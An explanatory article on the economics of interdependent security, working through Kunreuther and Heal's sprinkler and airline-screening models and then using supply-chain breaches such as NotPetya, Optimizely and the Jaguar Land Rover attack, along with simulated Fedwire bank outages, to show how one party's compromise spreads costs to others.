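# Interdependent security in networks: how one compromised node raises the risk to its neighbours

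## What makes security interdependent?

Security is interdependent when one party's risk depends partly on how well others protect themselves. Economists have applied the idea to airlines, computer networks, companies with several divisions and infectious disease, but it is easiest to see in a block of flats.

Suppose Anna and Ben own neighbouring flats, and each is deciding whether to pay for a sprinkler. A sprinkler puts out a fire that starts in its owner's kitchen, but does much less against one that has already taken hold next door and comes through the wall. The benefit Anna gets from a sprinkler therefore depends on Ben. Hers removes nearly all of her fire risk if he has one too, but if he doesn't, she can still lose her flat to a fire that starts in his. The economists Kunreuther and Heal (2002) used sprinklers as one of their examples in *Interdependent Security*, and assumed that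 a sprinkler gives no protection at all against a fire from another flat. This assumption is harsher than real life, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

### The basic terms, in two flats

Each flat is a node, meaning a party or asset that can be compromised. An edge is a link along which a compromise can pass, such as a shared wall or a stairwell. The insurance agent for Heal's building told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor it starts on, damages two floors above through smoke and flames, and damages two below through the water used to put it out. This is one agent's rule of thumb, but it illustrates that edges have a limited reach and that the harm passing along them, such as water damage downstairs, can differ from the original harm.

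Two probabilities describe the danger. The direct risk, *p*, is the chance that an unprotected party suffers a loss that starts with itself, here a fire in its own flat. The transfer risk, *q*, is the chance that an unprotected party passes on a compromise that harms another. In a block of flats, *q* is the chance that a fire both starts in one flat and spreads to harm another, so it can't be larger than *p*.

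In the December 2002 version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal worked through a case with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, a loss *L* of 1,000 and a cost of protection *c* of 185. For Anna and Ben, that means a one in five chance of a fire at home, with half of those fires reaching the neighbour. (Real flats burn far less often. Large probabilities just make the effects easier to see.) Anna's expected cost then depends on both choices:

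| | Ben has a sprinkler | Ben has none |
|---|---|---|
| Anna installs one | 185 | 285 |
| Anna goes without | 200 | 280 |

If both have sprinklers, Anna pays 185 and nothing burns. If only Ben has them, she loses an average of *pL* = 200, all from her own fires. If only Anna has them, she pays 185 and loses an average of *qL* = 100 from fires that start in Ben's flat. That 100 is a negative externality, an uncompensated cost that one party's choice imposes on others. If neither has sprinklers, Anna expects to lose 200 from her own fires and (1 − *p*)*qL* = 80 from Ben's. The loss from Ben's fires is 80 rather than 100 because they cost her nothing extra if her own fire has already destroyed her flat.

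A sprinkler saves Anna 200 in the row where Ben is protected and 280 − 100 = 180 in the row where he isn't. The difference of 20 is *p* × *q* × *L*. In two cases out of a hundred, fires would have come from both sides, so Anna's sprinkler stops her own fire but she still loses the flat to Ben's.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. If sprinklers cost 150, installing one is a dominant strategy for Anna, since even the lower saving of 180 is more than the price. If they cost 250, not installing one is dominant. At 185 she has no dominant strategy, because installing is her best choice only if Ben installs too.

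Ben is in the same position. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, and at a price of 185 there are two. In one, both owners install sprinklers and each pays 185. In the other, neither installs and each expects to lose 280. The second is worse for both, but Anna can't improve her position alone, because installing a sprinkler while Ben has none would raise her expected cost from 280 to 285.

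The drop from 200 to 180 grows with the number of unprotected neighbours. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for fire, each additional unprotected flat within reach cuts the remaining value of Anna's sprinkler by a tenth (the value of *q*). With four such neighbours the sprinkler is worth about 131 to her, and with ten about 70. A sprinkler priced at 100 would therefore be well worth buying in a detached house but not in a block with ten such neighbours. Real fires have limited reach, so only nearby flats count, which caps the effect.

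### Three features that produce under-protection

Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, traced the problem to three features: the loss happens at most once, each party's risk depends on what others do, and the outcome is uncertain. They wrote that these features together are sufficient for there to be equilibria with too little investment in protection. The features make underinvestment possible but don't guarantee it. All three are present when sprinklers cost 150, and both owners still install them.

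**The loss happens at most once.** Heal and Kunreuther's examples include death, bankruptcy and the destruction of an aircraft. Ben's carelessness affects Anna's decision only because her flat can burn down at most once. If it could burn down twice in the same year, costing her 1,000 each time, and Ben were unprotected, she would expect to lose 300 without a sprinkler and 100 with one. The sprinkler would save her 200, the same as when Ben is protected, so his carelessness would still cost her money but would no longer affect her decision. The assumption fits a burnt flat well, but it fits less well where losses accumulate, as when a company loses customer records in March and again in June. In those cases the model probably overstates how much a careless neighbour discourages protection.

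**Each party's risk depends on what others do.** The edge between the flats represents this dependence. If a perfect firewall separated Anna's flat from Ben's, *q* would be zero and her sprinkler would be worth 200 whatever he did.

**The outcome is uncertain.** Nobody knows whether there will be a fire, or whether it will spread. If a fire in Ben's flat were certain to start and certain to reach Anna's, her sprinkler would save her nothing. Because such a fire is only possible, the sprinkler keeps part of its value, and whether it is worth buying depends on its price. Heal and Kunreuther contrasted this with the standard prisoner's dilemma in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, a later appendix to a National Academies report on bioterrorism. In that game, the players know for certain what each pair of choices will bring. Each does better by refusing to cooperate, but both end up worse off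 than if they had cooperated.

That comparison also suggests that uncertainty is the least essential of the three features, because the prisoner's dilemma leads to a bad joint result without any element of chance. Heal and Kunreuther claimed only that the three features together are enough to produce under-protection, not that all three are necessary.

### Where the idea came from

Part of the idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how individual choices add up to results that nobody chose. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, analysed neighbourhood "tipping", which the political scientist Morton Grodzins had described in 1957. Residents differ in how much change in their street's make-up they will accept. When the least tolerant leave, the mix shifts further, which can push the next group past their limit and lead to more departures. Schelling concluded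 that "there is no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results." Kunreuther and Heal applied tipping to security, asking whether investment by enough parties could lead all the rest to invest too.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 prompted Kunreuther, at the Wharton School, and Heal, at Columbia University, to ask whether firms have adequate incentives to invest in protection against terrorism. They released the first version of their paper in April 2002, and its main case was an airline that accepts bags from other airlines. That October, they and the economist Peter Orszag presented the argument to policymakers in a Brookings Institution brief, *Interdependent Security* (Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag, 2002). The brief gave perhaps the plainest account of the mechanism, which is that a careless neighbour lowers the benefit of protecting yourself without changing the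 cost. The *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* published the original paper in 2003. In July of that year, *You Only Die Once* extended the model to parties with different costs and risks.

Kunreuther and Heal believed that nobody had examined the problem before. The closest work they knew of, also about fire, was a January 2002 paper by Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz on the best size for a fire department. Orszag and Stiglitz pointed out that homeowners overlook the benefit that a safer house brings to the people next door, so Anna ignores what her sprinkler does for Ben. Kunreuther and Heal added that each owner's own reason to take precautions weakens as the number of unprotected homes grows, which they said the earlier paper had not shown. Anna's sprinkler is worth less to her if Ben doesn't have one.

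Researchers still build on the model. *BRAID* (2026) trains a neural network to find the Nash equilibria of such games on networks, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases a theorem about under-investment on the same externality.

### Three questions that people often confuse

How easily fire spreads in a building, whether the owners will buy sprinklers, and whether they should be made to buy them are separate questions that are easy to conflate. Even if fire spreads easily, it doesn't follow that the owners won't buy sprinklers, or that they should be made to if they don't.

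How a compromise spreads depends on walls, smoke and wiring in a building, or on software and passwords in a computer network. An engineer can work it out without knowing what the people involved want. The extent of the damage varies from case to case. A fire can damage several flats besides the one where it began, whereas a bomb in a transferred suitcase destroys only one plane.

*A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, by Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, defines an interdependent security game as one with several selfish but non-malicious players, each choosing whether to invest in security, where a player's risk depends on the investments of some or all of the others. Its notation separates a player's risk from the player's incentive to reduce it. One function gives the risk, given everyone's investments, and a separate payoff function subtracts the player's expected loss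 and security spending. In most of the models surveyed, the attacker is a background threat, much like fire, rather than a player.

What would be best for all? For Anna and Ben, this means the pair of choices with the lowest total cost. With the same numbers as before, only the price of a sprinkler needs to change to pull the answers apart:

| Price of a sprinkler | What each owner has reason to do | What costs the two least in total |
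|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Install, whatever the other does | Both install |
| 180 to 200 | Install only if the other does | Both install |
| 200 to 280 | Go without, whatever the other does | Both install |
| Above 280 | Go without, whatever the other does | Neither installs |

Fire spreads in the same way in all four rows. In the top row the owners protect themselves without help, and in the bottom row they are right not to install sprinklers. The two middle rows present different problems. When a sprinkler costs between 180 and 200, the owners face the coordination problem that Kunreuther and Heal described. If Ben can convince Anna that he will install a sprinkler, she has reason to install one too. When it costs between 200 and 280, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Ben's promise is not enough, because Anna saves money by going without a sprinkler even if he keeps it.

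The 180 to 200 row also shows why it is risky to infer people's motives from their actions. One block might have sprinklers in every flat and another might have none, even though the owners in both face the same costs and care equally about fire. The blocks differ only in what owners expect their neighbours to do. Schelling made the same point about segregated neighbourhoods, where the overall pattern is usually a poor guide to what individual residents want.

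Which outcome is "best for all" also depends on whose costs are included. The table adds up the costs of two owners and leaves out tenants, firefighters and the shop on the ground floor. Kunreuther and Heal noted that a building's collapse can disrupt people who own no part of it. Including their losses would raise the highest price at which sprinklers are worth buying.

So far the choice has been all or nothing, but Muermann and Kunreuther (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, let owners choose how much to spend on lowering their risk of fire. In their model, every fire spreads to the other flat, and each owner has full insurance at a premium that matches the risk. They found that owners who decide separately spend less than they would if fire could not spread. Owners who decide jointly should spend more than they would without spread, provided the starting risk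 is below one half.

Neighbours who decide separately can spend much less on protection than they would if they decided together. Suppose the starting risk is 20 per cent, the loss is 1,000, and cutting the risk costs 10,000 times the square of the reduction, the form of cost that Muermann and Kunreuther used in their illustration. An owner whose flat has no neighbours would spend 25 and reduce the risk of a fire at home to 15 per cent. Two neighbours deciding separately would spend about 18 each and reduce it to 15.8 per cent. Deciding together, they would spend about 79 each and reduce it to 11.1 per cent, and each owner's total bill, including the insurance premium, would fall from about 309 to 289.

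## How have real compromises spread, and what did they cost others?

Companies create most of the edges between them deliberately, unlike the wall between Anna's flat and Ben's. A company lets a supplier install software on its servers, add code to its website or log in to its cloud storage, and sets its defences to let the supplier through. An attacker who takes over the supplier can then get through as well.

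### What the neighbour trusts

**Software updates.** cPGuard is a security program for Linux servers that host websites. On 2 November 2026, an attacker placed fake versions of it in the storage from which its maker, OPSShield, distributes updates. Over the next 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 customer servers installed a fake version (Zorz, *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, 2026).

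What passed along the edge was a short script that ran with full control of each server. It copied scrambled passwords, login keys and keys to cloud storage, and left a hidden way back in. The customers' defences didn't stop it because cPGuard was one of those defences, and they had given it full control so that it could do its job. OPSShield reported that the stolen files went to its own licensing server, which cPGuard contacts in normal use, so the traffic would probably have looked ordinary. Prompt updating, which is usually good practice, made things worse here, since a server that checked for updates a few hours later could have missed the fake version altogether. The figure of 2,950 covers only the first step, because the stolen keys may open other machines. (A poisoned security scanner also figured in the breach of the AI tool LiteLLM, which TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack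 sees terabytes of data* linked to more than 2,500 organisations in August 2026.)

**Embedded code.** Companies add Optimizely's code to their web pages to show different versions to different visitors and compare the results. Each visitor's browser runs that code. For about 16 hours on 16 November 2026, the code contained malicious additions on at least 178 sites, including those of CNN, HSBC and the BBC, according to *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* (Cimpanu, 2026). The first additions replaced cryptocurrency addresses that visitors copied and pasted, so that payments would go to the attackers. Later ones collected card details, cookies and images of the page, and finally tried to install malware on older iPhones.

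The attackers didn't need to break into any of the 178 companies. Even if a bank had guarded its own servers perfectly, its visitors would still have received the attackers' code, because the bank's website instructed their browsers to trust Optimizely. The visitors had even less control, since they had chosen to deal with the bank and most had probably never heard of Optimizely. The figure of 178 counts websites, so it gives little indication of how many people lost money.

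Qubole is a data platform that works inside its customers' Amazon cloud accounts. Each customer grants it access by creating a "role", a set of permissions that Qubole's account may use. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker used credentials from a Qubole account to take on these roles and copy data and secrets from several customers (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026, *Trusted by Default*). The attacker also tested other credentials found during the attack, looking for a way into more systems. Arghire (2026) reported more than a dozen victims in *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*.

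The customers' systems let the attacker in because the credentials were genuine. Sentra, the security firm that first noticed the attack, reports in *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer’s Data Exposed* (2026) that the main clue was where the logins came from. Sentra and Wiz, the firm that published the analysis by Morrow and colleagues, both sell protection against this kind of attack, so their accounts are partly advertising, but they are also the firms that saw the evidence.

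Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole* (2026) reported that some victims had stopped using Qubole but had never withdrawn its permissions. The economic model in the previous section doesn't explain this well. Anna goes without a sprinkler because it costs more than it is worth to her, but a company gains nothing by leaving a former supplier's access open and could close it for almost nothing. These firms seem to have forgotten that the edge existed, and no change in their neighbours' behaviour would have reminded them.

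A breach at a company that stores credentials can also burden customers whose accounts nobody enters. Arghire (2026) reported in *Acquia Data Breach Puts Customer Credentials at Risk* on 4 December that attackers stole configuration data from customers' environments at Acquia, a web platform company. Acquia urged customers to revoke and reissue any credentials they had stored there, which meant work for each of them whether or not anyone had misused their credentials.

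**Other machines on the same network.** In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that made the data on infected computers unreadable. It entered through a Ukrainian accounting program that firms used for tax reporting, then spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies through their networks around the world (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*).

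NotPetya did the most damage in "flat" networks, which have few internal barriers and whose machines accept logins from each other. Microsoft had already released a fix for the main weakness it exploited, but NotPetya could infect a computer without the fix, collect passwords from its memory and use them to log in to computers that had the fix. Kunreuther and Heal's assumption that a sprinkler is useless against a fire from next door was therefore close to the truth for a patched computer in one of these networks, though it seemed too harsh for apartments.

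Crosignani and colleagues collected the costs that eight listed companies reported. Dividing each cost by the company's total assets gives a rough idea of how hard it was hit:

| Company | Reported cost | Share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | 0.68% |
| FedEx | $400 million | 1.21% |
| Maersk | $300 million | 0.44% |
| Mondelez | $180 million | 0.27% |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | 0.48% |
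| Nuance | $92 million | 1.58% |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | 0.56% |
| WPP | $15 million | 0.04% |

WPP, an advertising group, lost far less for its size than the others did. Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to its systems not being fully integrated, which gave NotPetya fewer connections to spread along. That is plausible, but WPP also had no ports or vaccine factories that NotPetya could halt, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separation between its systems helped.

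### Losses without a breach

A compromise can also cost a neighbour money without reaching any of its machines. Gofman (2020), in discussion slides on *Pirates without Borders*, distinguished three ways an attack on one firm can affect its trading partners. Malware can spread from the firm's computer systems to theirs. The firm can buy and deliver less, which hurts its suppliers and customers. It can also run short of cash and take longer to pay its suppliers or give its customers less time to pay.

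A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in late August 2025 also hurt its suppliers, as orders for parts stopped and payments slowed. The attack led the carmaker to shut down its computer systems, and its main British factories stopped for about five weeks. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 25 September, JLR said it was working through a backlog of payments to suppliers, and that the centre supplying parts to its retailers was only then returning to full operation.

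JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands more indirect ones. Some cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one owner took out a personally backed loan to keep the business going, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyber incidents. The shutdown threatened to bankrupt some of these firms (The Record, *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group*), and the government provided a £1.5 billion loan guarantee to support them (Retail Systems, *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*).

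A supplier could not have prevented any of this by improving its own computer security, but cash in the bank or a second large customer would have helped. Unlike a sprinkler, which stops fires that start at home, these reduce the harm from a neighbour's failure without making that failure less likely.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. JLR bears over half of the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, which leaves less than £950 million for everyone else.

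The Centre modelled this figure by assuming that JLR lost about £108 million in fixed costs and profit for each week without production, or £540 million over five weeks. It also assumed that output would recover at a steady rate from 8 October to early January 2026. On those assumptions, the recovery period adds the equivalent of just over six more weeks of lost production, or nearly £700 million, before accounting for any overtime to catch up. Most of JLR's modelled production loss therefore falls in a period that had barely begun when the Centre stopped collecting information on 17 October. The Centre acknowledged that its estimate was sensitive to the recovery date.

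It also left out JLR's overseas operations and all suppliers and dealers outside the UK, and assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. Both choices lower the figure. Retail Systems cited analysts who put the loss at about £50 million a week, less than half the Centre's figure, though the two may not count the same things. Auto Express quoted Ilia Kolochenko of the British Computer Society, who warned that £2 billion could be a small fraction of the true loss if rivals obtained JLR's trade secrets. He called the theft only possible and gave no estimate of that loss, but his warning is a reason to doubt the upper end of the range.

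The model also lacks a comparison group, which weakens it as evidence of spillover. The Independent reported that JLR was already cutting up to 500 UK jobs as American tariffs took effect. Some suppliers might have lost orders that autumn anyway. To isolate the effect of an attack, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

### NotPetya's effect on customers

Crosignani and colleagues tried to find this out for the firms that traded with NotPetya's victims. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles to identify the eight listed firms in the table above. In a commercial database of almost a million supply relationships, they found 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight. They then collected annual accounts from 2014 to 2018 for 15,781 companies, most of which had no link to a victim.

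Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period, so that anything affecting both groups cancels out. In their example, two American firms of similar size make medical equipment. One ships its goods with Maersk, which NotPetya hit, and the other with Evergreen Marine, which it did not hit. Suppose the Maersk customer's annual profit falls from 5 per cent of its assets to 4 per cent, while the Evergreen customer's rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent. The estimated effect is a fall of 1.3 percentage points, which is the Maersk customer's 1-point fall plus the Evergreen customer's 0.3-point rise.

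The authors made this comparison across the whole sample, matching each customer with firms in the same country, industry and size group. In their main estimate, customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical level in the sample. The standard error was 0.6 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. They can therefore be fairly confident that profitability fell, but much less confident about how much.

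The attack probably caused the fall. A firm's own security may affect how badly malware hurts it, but is unlikely to affect whether its shipping company has an office in Ukraine. Affected customers and their peers followed similar trends before 2017. The estimate also stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 points when affected customers were compared only with firms that bought from the same industries.

Customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points of profitability, while those with five or more showed no loss. Losses were larger when the victim made specialised products, which are harder to replace. The customers' own customers showed no detectable effect, so this cascade seems to have stopped after one step. Affected firms coped by spending their cash reserves and drawing on bank credit at higher interest rates, and they didn't cut jobs or investment.

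Within six months, affected customers had also formed 13 to 15 per cent more new relationships in the victim's industry than similar firms had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the attacked supplier. A supplier that expects to lose customers after an attack has some reason to consider their losses when deciding how well to protect itself, even if it never compensates them.

The study's best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims reported. This figure deserves less weight than the regression behind it. The authors said they combined their estimate with the customers' average size and profitability. Their published averages imply that the customers earned about $560 billion a year on assets of about $9.1 trillion. A 1.3 *per cent* cut in those profits comes to $7.3 billion, which seems to be how they reached the figure.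 But they had estimated a fall of 1.3 *percentage points* in the ratio of profit to assets, which would be about $118 billion a year on assets of $9.1 trillion.

The larger figure isn't credible either. The regression gives small and large customers equal weight, but the largest quarter of firms held about four-fifths of the assets and may have suffered much less than the average. The paper calls its figure conservative, and it may well be. The data support the conclusion that customers probably lost more in total than the victims did, but the multiple of four depends on how one scales up the estimate.

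According to the paper, the estimate is a lower bound because some private firms may have hidden an infection, which would put their customers in the comparison group and make the effect look smaller. This reasoning leaves out two errors that could make the effect look larger. Some of the affected customers may have had undisclosed infections of their own, so the study would count a direct loss as a spillover. Rivals may also have won business that affected customers lost, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the customers' actual losses.

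The study found no significant effect on the victims' *suppliers*, whereas suppliers were badly hurt in the JLR case. The difference is probably due to how much each supplier depended on the attacked firm. A large listed company that sells to Maersk can usually sell to others as well, and may even keep delivering to Maersk, while a small firm that makes seats for one carmaker has no other customer. Crosignani and colleagues did find a larger drop among suppliers with few customers, but it was not statistically significant. Their data also covered mainly large listed firms, so their result is weak evidence about small suppliers.

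### A simulated attack on a large bank

*Cyber Risk in the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) simulates a cyberattack because no real one has yet produced similar data on payments between large American banks. It uses 2018 records of payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, which carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day. The five most active banks sent close to half of that amount.

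The simulation replays a real day of payments, except that one of these five banks sends none. The attacked bank still receives payments, because Fedwire completes a payment at the sender's request and needs nothing from the recipient, so money builds up there. All other banks pay as they did on the real day, and the simulation calculates how much each would have left in its account at the Federal Reserve by the evening.

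In the simulation, a bank counts as "impaired" if its balance ends the day more than two standard deviations below its own average for the previous 30 days. Suppose a bank's balance averages $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, so its threshold is $8 billion. On the real day, the bank finished with $9.5 billion. If $2 billion of that came from the attacked bank, the receiving bank finishes the simulated day with $7.5 billion and counts as impaired.

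On average, an attack on one of the top five banks impaired 6 per cent of the other institutions, but these were mostly large banks and held about 38 per cent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average share of the network impaired at 31 per cent. On either figure, most of the damage passes from one large bank to another, which a count of affected banks would not show.

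This design separates spillover from other causes more cleanly than any study of a real attack could, because the two versions of the day differ only in the missing payments. A few banks would have fallen below their threshold even without the attack. Removing impaired banks that expected no payments from the attacked bank hardly changed the results.

The results depend on the rules of the simulation. A bank counts as impaired if it ends one day with unusually little cash. Such a bank hasn't failed, and the Federal Reserve could lend it more. How much cash a bank needs can't be observed, so this threshold is the study's best substitute. The simulation also leaves out about half of Fedwire's participants, mostly for lack of data on their size, which probably understates the spread.

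Real banks would also react, and could hold back payments to protect their own balances, depriving others of money they were expecting. When the model included this reaction, the number of impaired banks rose only slightly, but the withheld payments could exceed two and a half times daily US economic output. If the attack lasted, the total shortfall would grow from an average of $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth.

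In another simulation, a technology provider with several large and medium-sized banks as clients failed, and banks with an average of 60 per cent of assets became impaired. That figure seems to include the clients themselves. As with Optimizely, the supplier linked organisations that otherwise have little to do with each other. On 9 per cent of days, a group of small American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could have impaired at least one of the largest institutions by failing together. Adding American branches of foreign banks of that size raised the share to 72 per cent of days. An attack on the worst days of 2018 would have done about 63 per cent more damage than one on an average day.

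In a later article, *When It Rains, It Pours*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) examined the connection between cyber vulnerability and financial conditions, which most earlier work had treated as independent. If banks are most vulnerable to an attack when money is already tight, averages from a calm year such as 2018 will understate the danger. Work outside banking has been more descriptive. Zhang, Ba and Li (2026), in *Cyberattacks in supply chains*, compared seven well-known attacks in sectors including retail, energy and healthcare, and traced how each entered, spread and ended. Such case studies can show which paths an attacker took, but unlike the NotPetya study, they don't estimate costs using a comparison group.

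### Gaps in the record

Most of what outsiders know about spread comes from victims who had to disclose it or security firms that chose to. American rules require listed companies, but not private ones, to disclose serious incidents to investors. Crosignani and colleagues left out unlisted organisations, such as hospitals and government agencies, because their other data sets would not have covered them. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee noted that little public information exists about specific attacks on banks. A commentary on their work on the economics blog Money and Banking noted that the data needed to judge a network's weak points are normally not public. The three researchers, who did have Fedwire records, all worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

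The attacks that become public are mostly large ones. Zhang and colleagues chose seven "landmark" cases, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre examined JLR because the damage was so great. An attack on a supplier that harms none of its customers rarely makes the news, so a collection of famous cases will make spread look more common and more damaging than it is. Cimpanu reports a small exception, in which versions of the Optimizely code also turned up on three other platforms but reached few customers. Nobody can use these incidents to estimate the transfer risk, *q*, without knowing how often attacks end like that. An estimate would require counting all the unprotected suppliers, including those that attackers never entered and those whose customers escaped harm.

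Loss figures for NotPetya are also hard to compare, because they can include postponed sales as well as permanent losses such as destroyed computers. The $43 million listed for Beiersdorf, for example, is close to the dollar value of €35 million in sales that the company had only postponed to the next quarter.

A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility for the JLR attack, but The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reported that by June 2026 investigators suspected Russian involvement. Muncaster (2026), in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, reported that experts saw signs of Kremlin-backed hackers in the unusual ransomware, the timing and the efforts to hide who was responsible. If they are right, the attackers may have picked JLR because so many other firms depended on it, and it may be a mistake to treat the attack as a background hazard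 like fire.

The largest gap in these accounts concerns motives. None reports what the suppliers had spent on security before the attack, how much more it would have cost to prevent the attack, or whether they had considered the harm to their customers. OPSShield still doesn't know how the attacker obtained the key to its update storage. The incidents show that compromises and losses pass between organisations, but not whether those organisations had protected themselves too little, or whether they did so because others would bear part of the losses.

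## Why might an airline decline to screen bags when others do not?

A model can show when spending little on security is sensible, even for a company that badly wants to avoid an attack. It can't establish why a particular company spent so little, and accounts of real breaches rarely explain this either. Kunreuther and Heal's main example is an airline deciding whether to buy a system that checks suitcases for bombs. Its planes carry bags from its own check-in desks and bags transferred from other airlines when passengers change planes. The system would check only the bags from its own desks, because Kunreuther and Heal assumed that there is no time to check transferred bags during a connection.

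### Two airlines

Airlines A and B are identical. On any trip, an airline without screening has a probability *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability *q* of accepting a bomb that it hands to the other airline, where it explodes. An explosion costs the airline that suffers it *L*. Screening costs *c* per trip and removes both dangers from the bags that the airline checks in. A's expected cost is then:

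| | B screens | B doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
| A doesn't screen | *pL* | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* |

The factor (1 − *p*) appears in the bottom right because A can lose its plane only once, just as Anna can lose her flat only once.

To decide whether to screen, A compares the two rows within a column. If B screens, A is better off screening when *c* < *pL*. If B doesn't, A is better off screening when *c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. Subtracting *qL* from both sides and factoring gives *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*). B's failure to screen therefore reduces the system's value to A by a fraction *q*.

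In the April 2002 version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal used *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 1,000. Screening is then worth 100 to A if B screens and 80 if B doesn't. If neither screens, each expects to lose 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280. These three numbers divide the possible costs of screening into the same four ranges as for sprinklers:

- Below 80, screening is a dominant strategy and both airlines do it.
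- From 80 to 100, "both screen" and "neither screens" are both Nash equilibria.
- From 100 to 280, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above 280, screening costs more than it saves even if both do it.

The condition for two equilibria should be *pL*(1 − *q*) < *c* < *pL*. Both the April and December versions of the paper print it backwards, as *pL* < *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*), which no cost can satisfy because *pL*(1 − *q*) is the smaller number.

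The prisoner's dilemma arises over a much wider range of screening costs than the coordination problem because most of the benefit of A's screening goes to B. A's screening saves A at most 100, but it saves B 180 or 200.

Kunreuther and Heal set the cost at 95, which is in the range with two equilibria:

| | B screens | B doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A pays 95, B pays 95 | A pays 295, B pays 100 |
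| A doesn't screen | A pays 100, B pays 295 | A pays 280, B pays 280 |

If B screens, A saves 5 by screening too. If B doesn't, screening raises A's costs by 15, from 280 to 295, because A pays 95 for a system that is worth only 80 to it. A situation where only one airline screens is unstable, because either airline would save money by switching to what the other does.

Two airlines can get stuck paying 280 each, when they could both pay 95, if each has to choose before it knows what the other will do. Screening when B doesn't costs A 15 more than not screening would, while not screening when B does costs A only 5 more than screening would. A should therefore screen only if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to do so. An airline that thinks the other will probably screen, at 60 or 70 per cent, still does better on average by not screening.

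These results depend on what *q* measures. The April version defines it as the chance that a dangerous bag, *once an airline has accepted it*, goes on to another airline. The payoffs, however, require *q* to be the chance that an airline both accepts a bomb and passes it on. If an airline accepted a bomb on 10 per cent of trips and passed on a fifth of those bombs, *q* would be 20 per cent under the April definition, but only 2 per cent of trips would endanger the other airline. A's own planes would face a risk of 8 per cent. Screening would be worth 80 to A if B screened and 78.4 if B didn't, so B's choice would hardly affect A's decision. The December version corrected the definition and left the payoffs unchanged.

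### More airlines at the hub

With *n* airlines exchanging bags, Kunreuther and Heal kept each airline's total risk of transferring a bomb at *q* and split it evenly among the other airlines. A bomb from one unprotected airline then reaches any particular other airline with probability *q*/(*n* − 1).

Take three airlines, with A screening and the other two not. Each of the others sends A a bomb with probability 0.1. A escapes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its chance of an explosion is 0.19 and its expected loss is 190. This is the external loss *X*, the expected loss that unprotected others impose on a party that has protected itself. The same reasoning for *n* airlines, with none of the others screening, gives:

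*X* = *L* × (1 − (1 − *q*/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1))

A's decision is the same as with two airlines, except that *X* replaces *qL*. A's cost is *c* + *X* if it screens and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*X* if it does not. Screening is therefore cheaper if *c* is less than *p*(*L* − *X*), the critical cost when nobody else screens.

For ten airlines, *X* is about 183 and the critical cost is about 81.7. The April paper prints *X* as 18.4 in one place and 18.6 in another. Kunreuther and Heal seem to have written *p* times *X*, which is about 18.3, instead of *X*. Their critical cost of 81.6 is almost right, so they apparently subtracted *p* times *X* correctly from *pL* = 100. The December version has the same mistake, giving *X* as 19.1 instead of about 95.7.

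As the number of airlines grows, *X* approaches *L*(1 − e^(−*q*)), where e is about 2.718. With *q* = 0.2 this is 181, and the critical cost is 81.9, compared with 80 for two airlines, so screening becomes slightly more attractive in a bigger group. This happens because two bombs can now reach A from different airlines, and the second does no further damage in the model, so the same expected number of bombs causes slightly fewer losses. Kunreuther and Heal explained the change by noting that a given bag is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. They are right about that, but more airlines are also sending bags, so the expected number of bombs reaching A stays at 0.2.

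In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther wrote that when transfers are very likely, the benefit of screening falls towards 63 per cent of what it would be without contagion. The figure should be 37 per cent, because at *q* = 1 the external loss approaches 63 per cent of *L* and the benefit is what remains. This case is only a mathematical boundary, since an airline would have to pass on a bomb on every trip.

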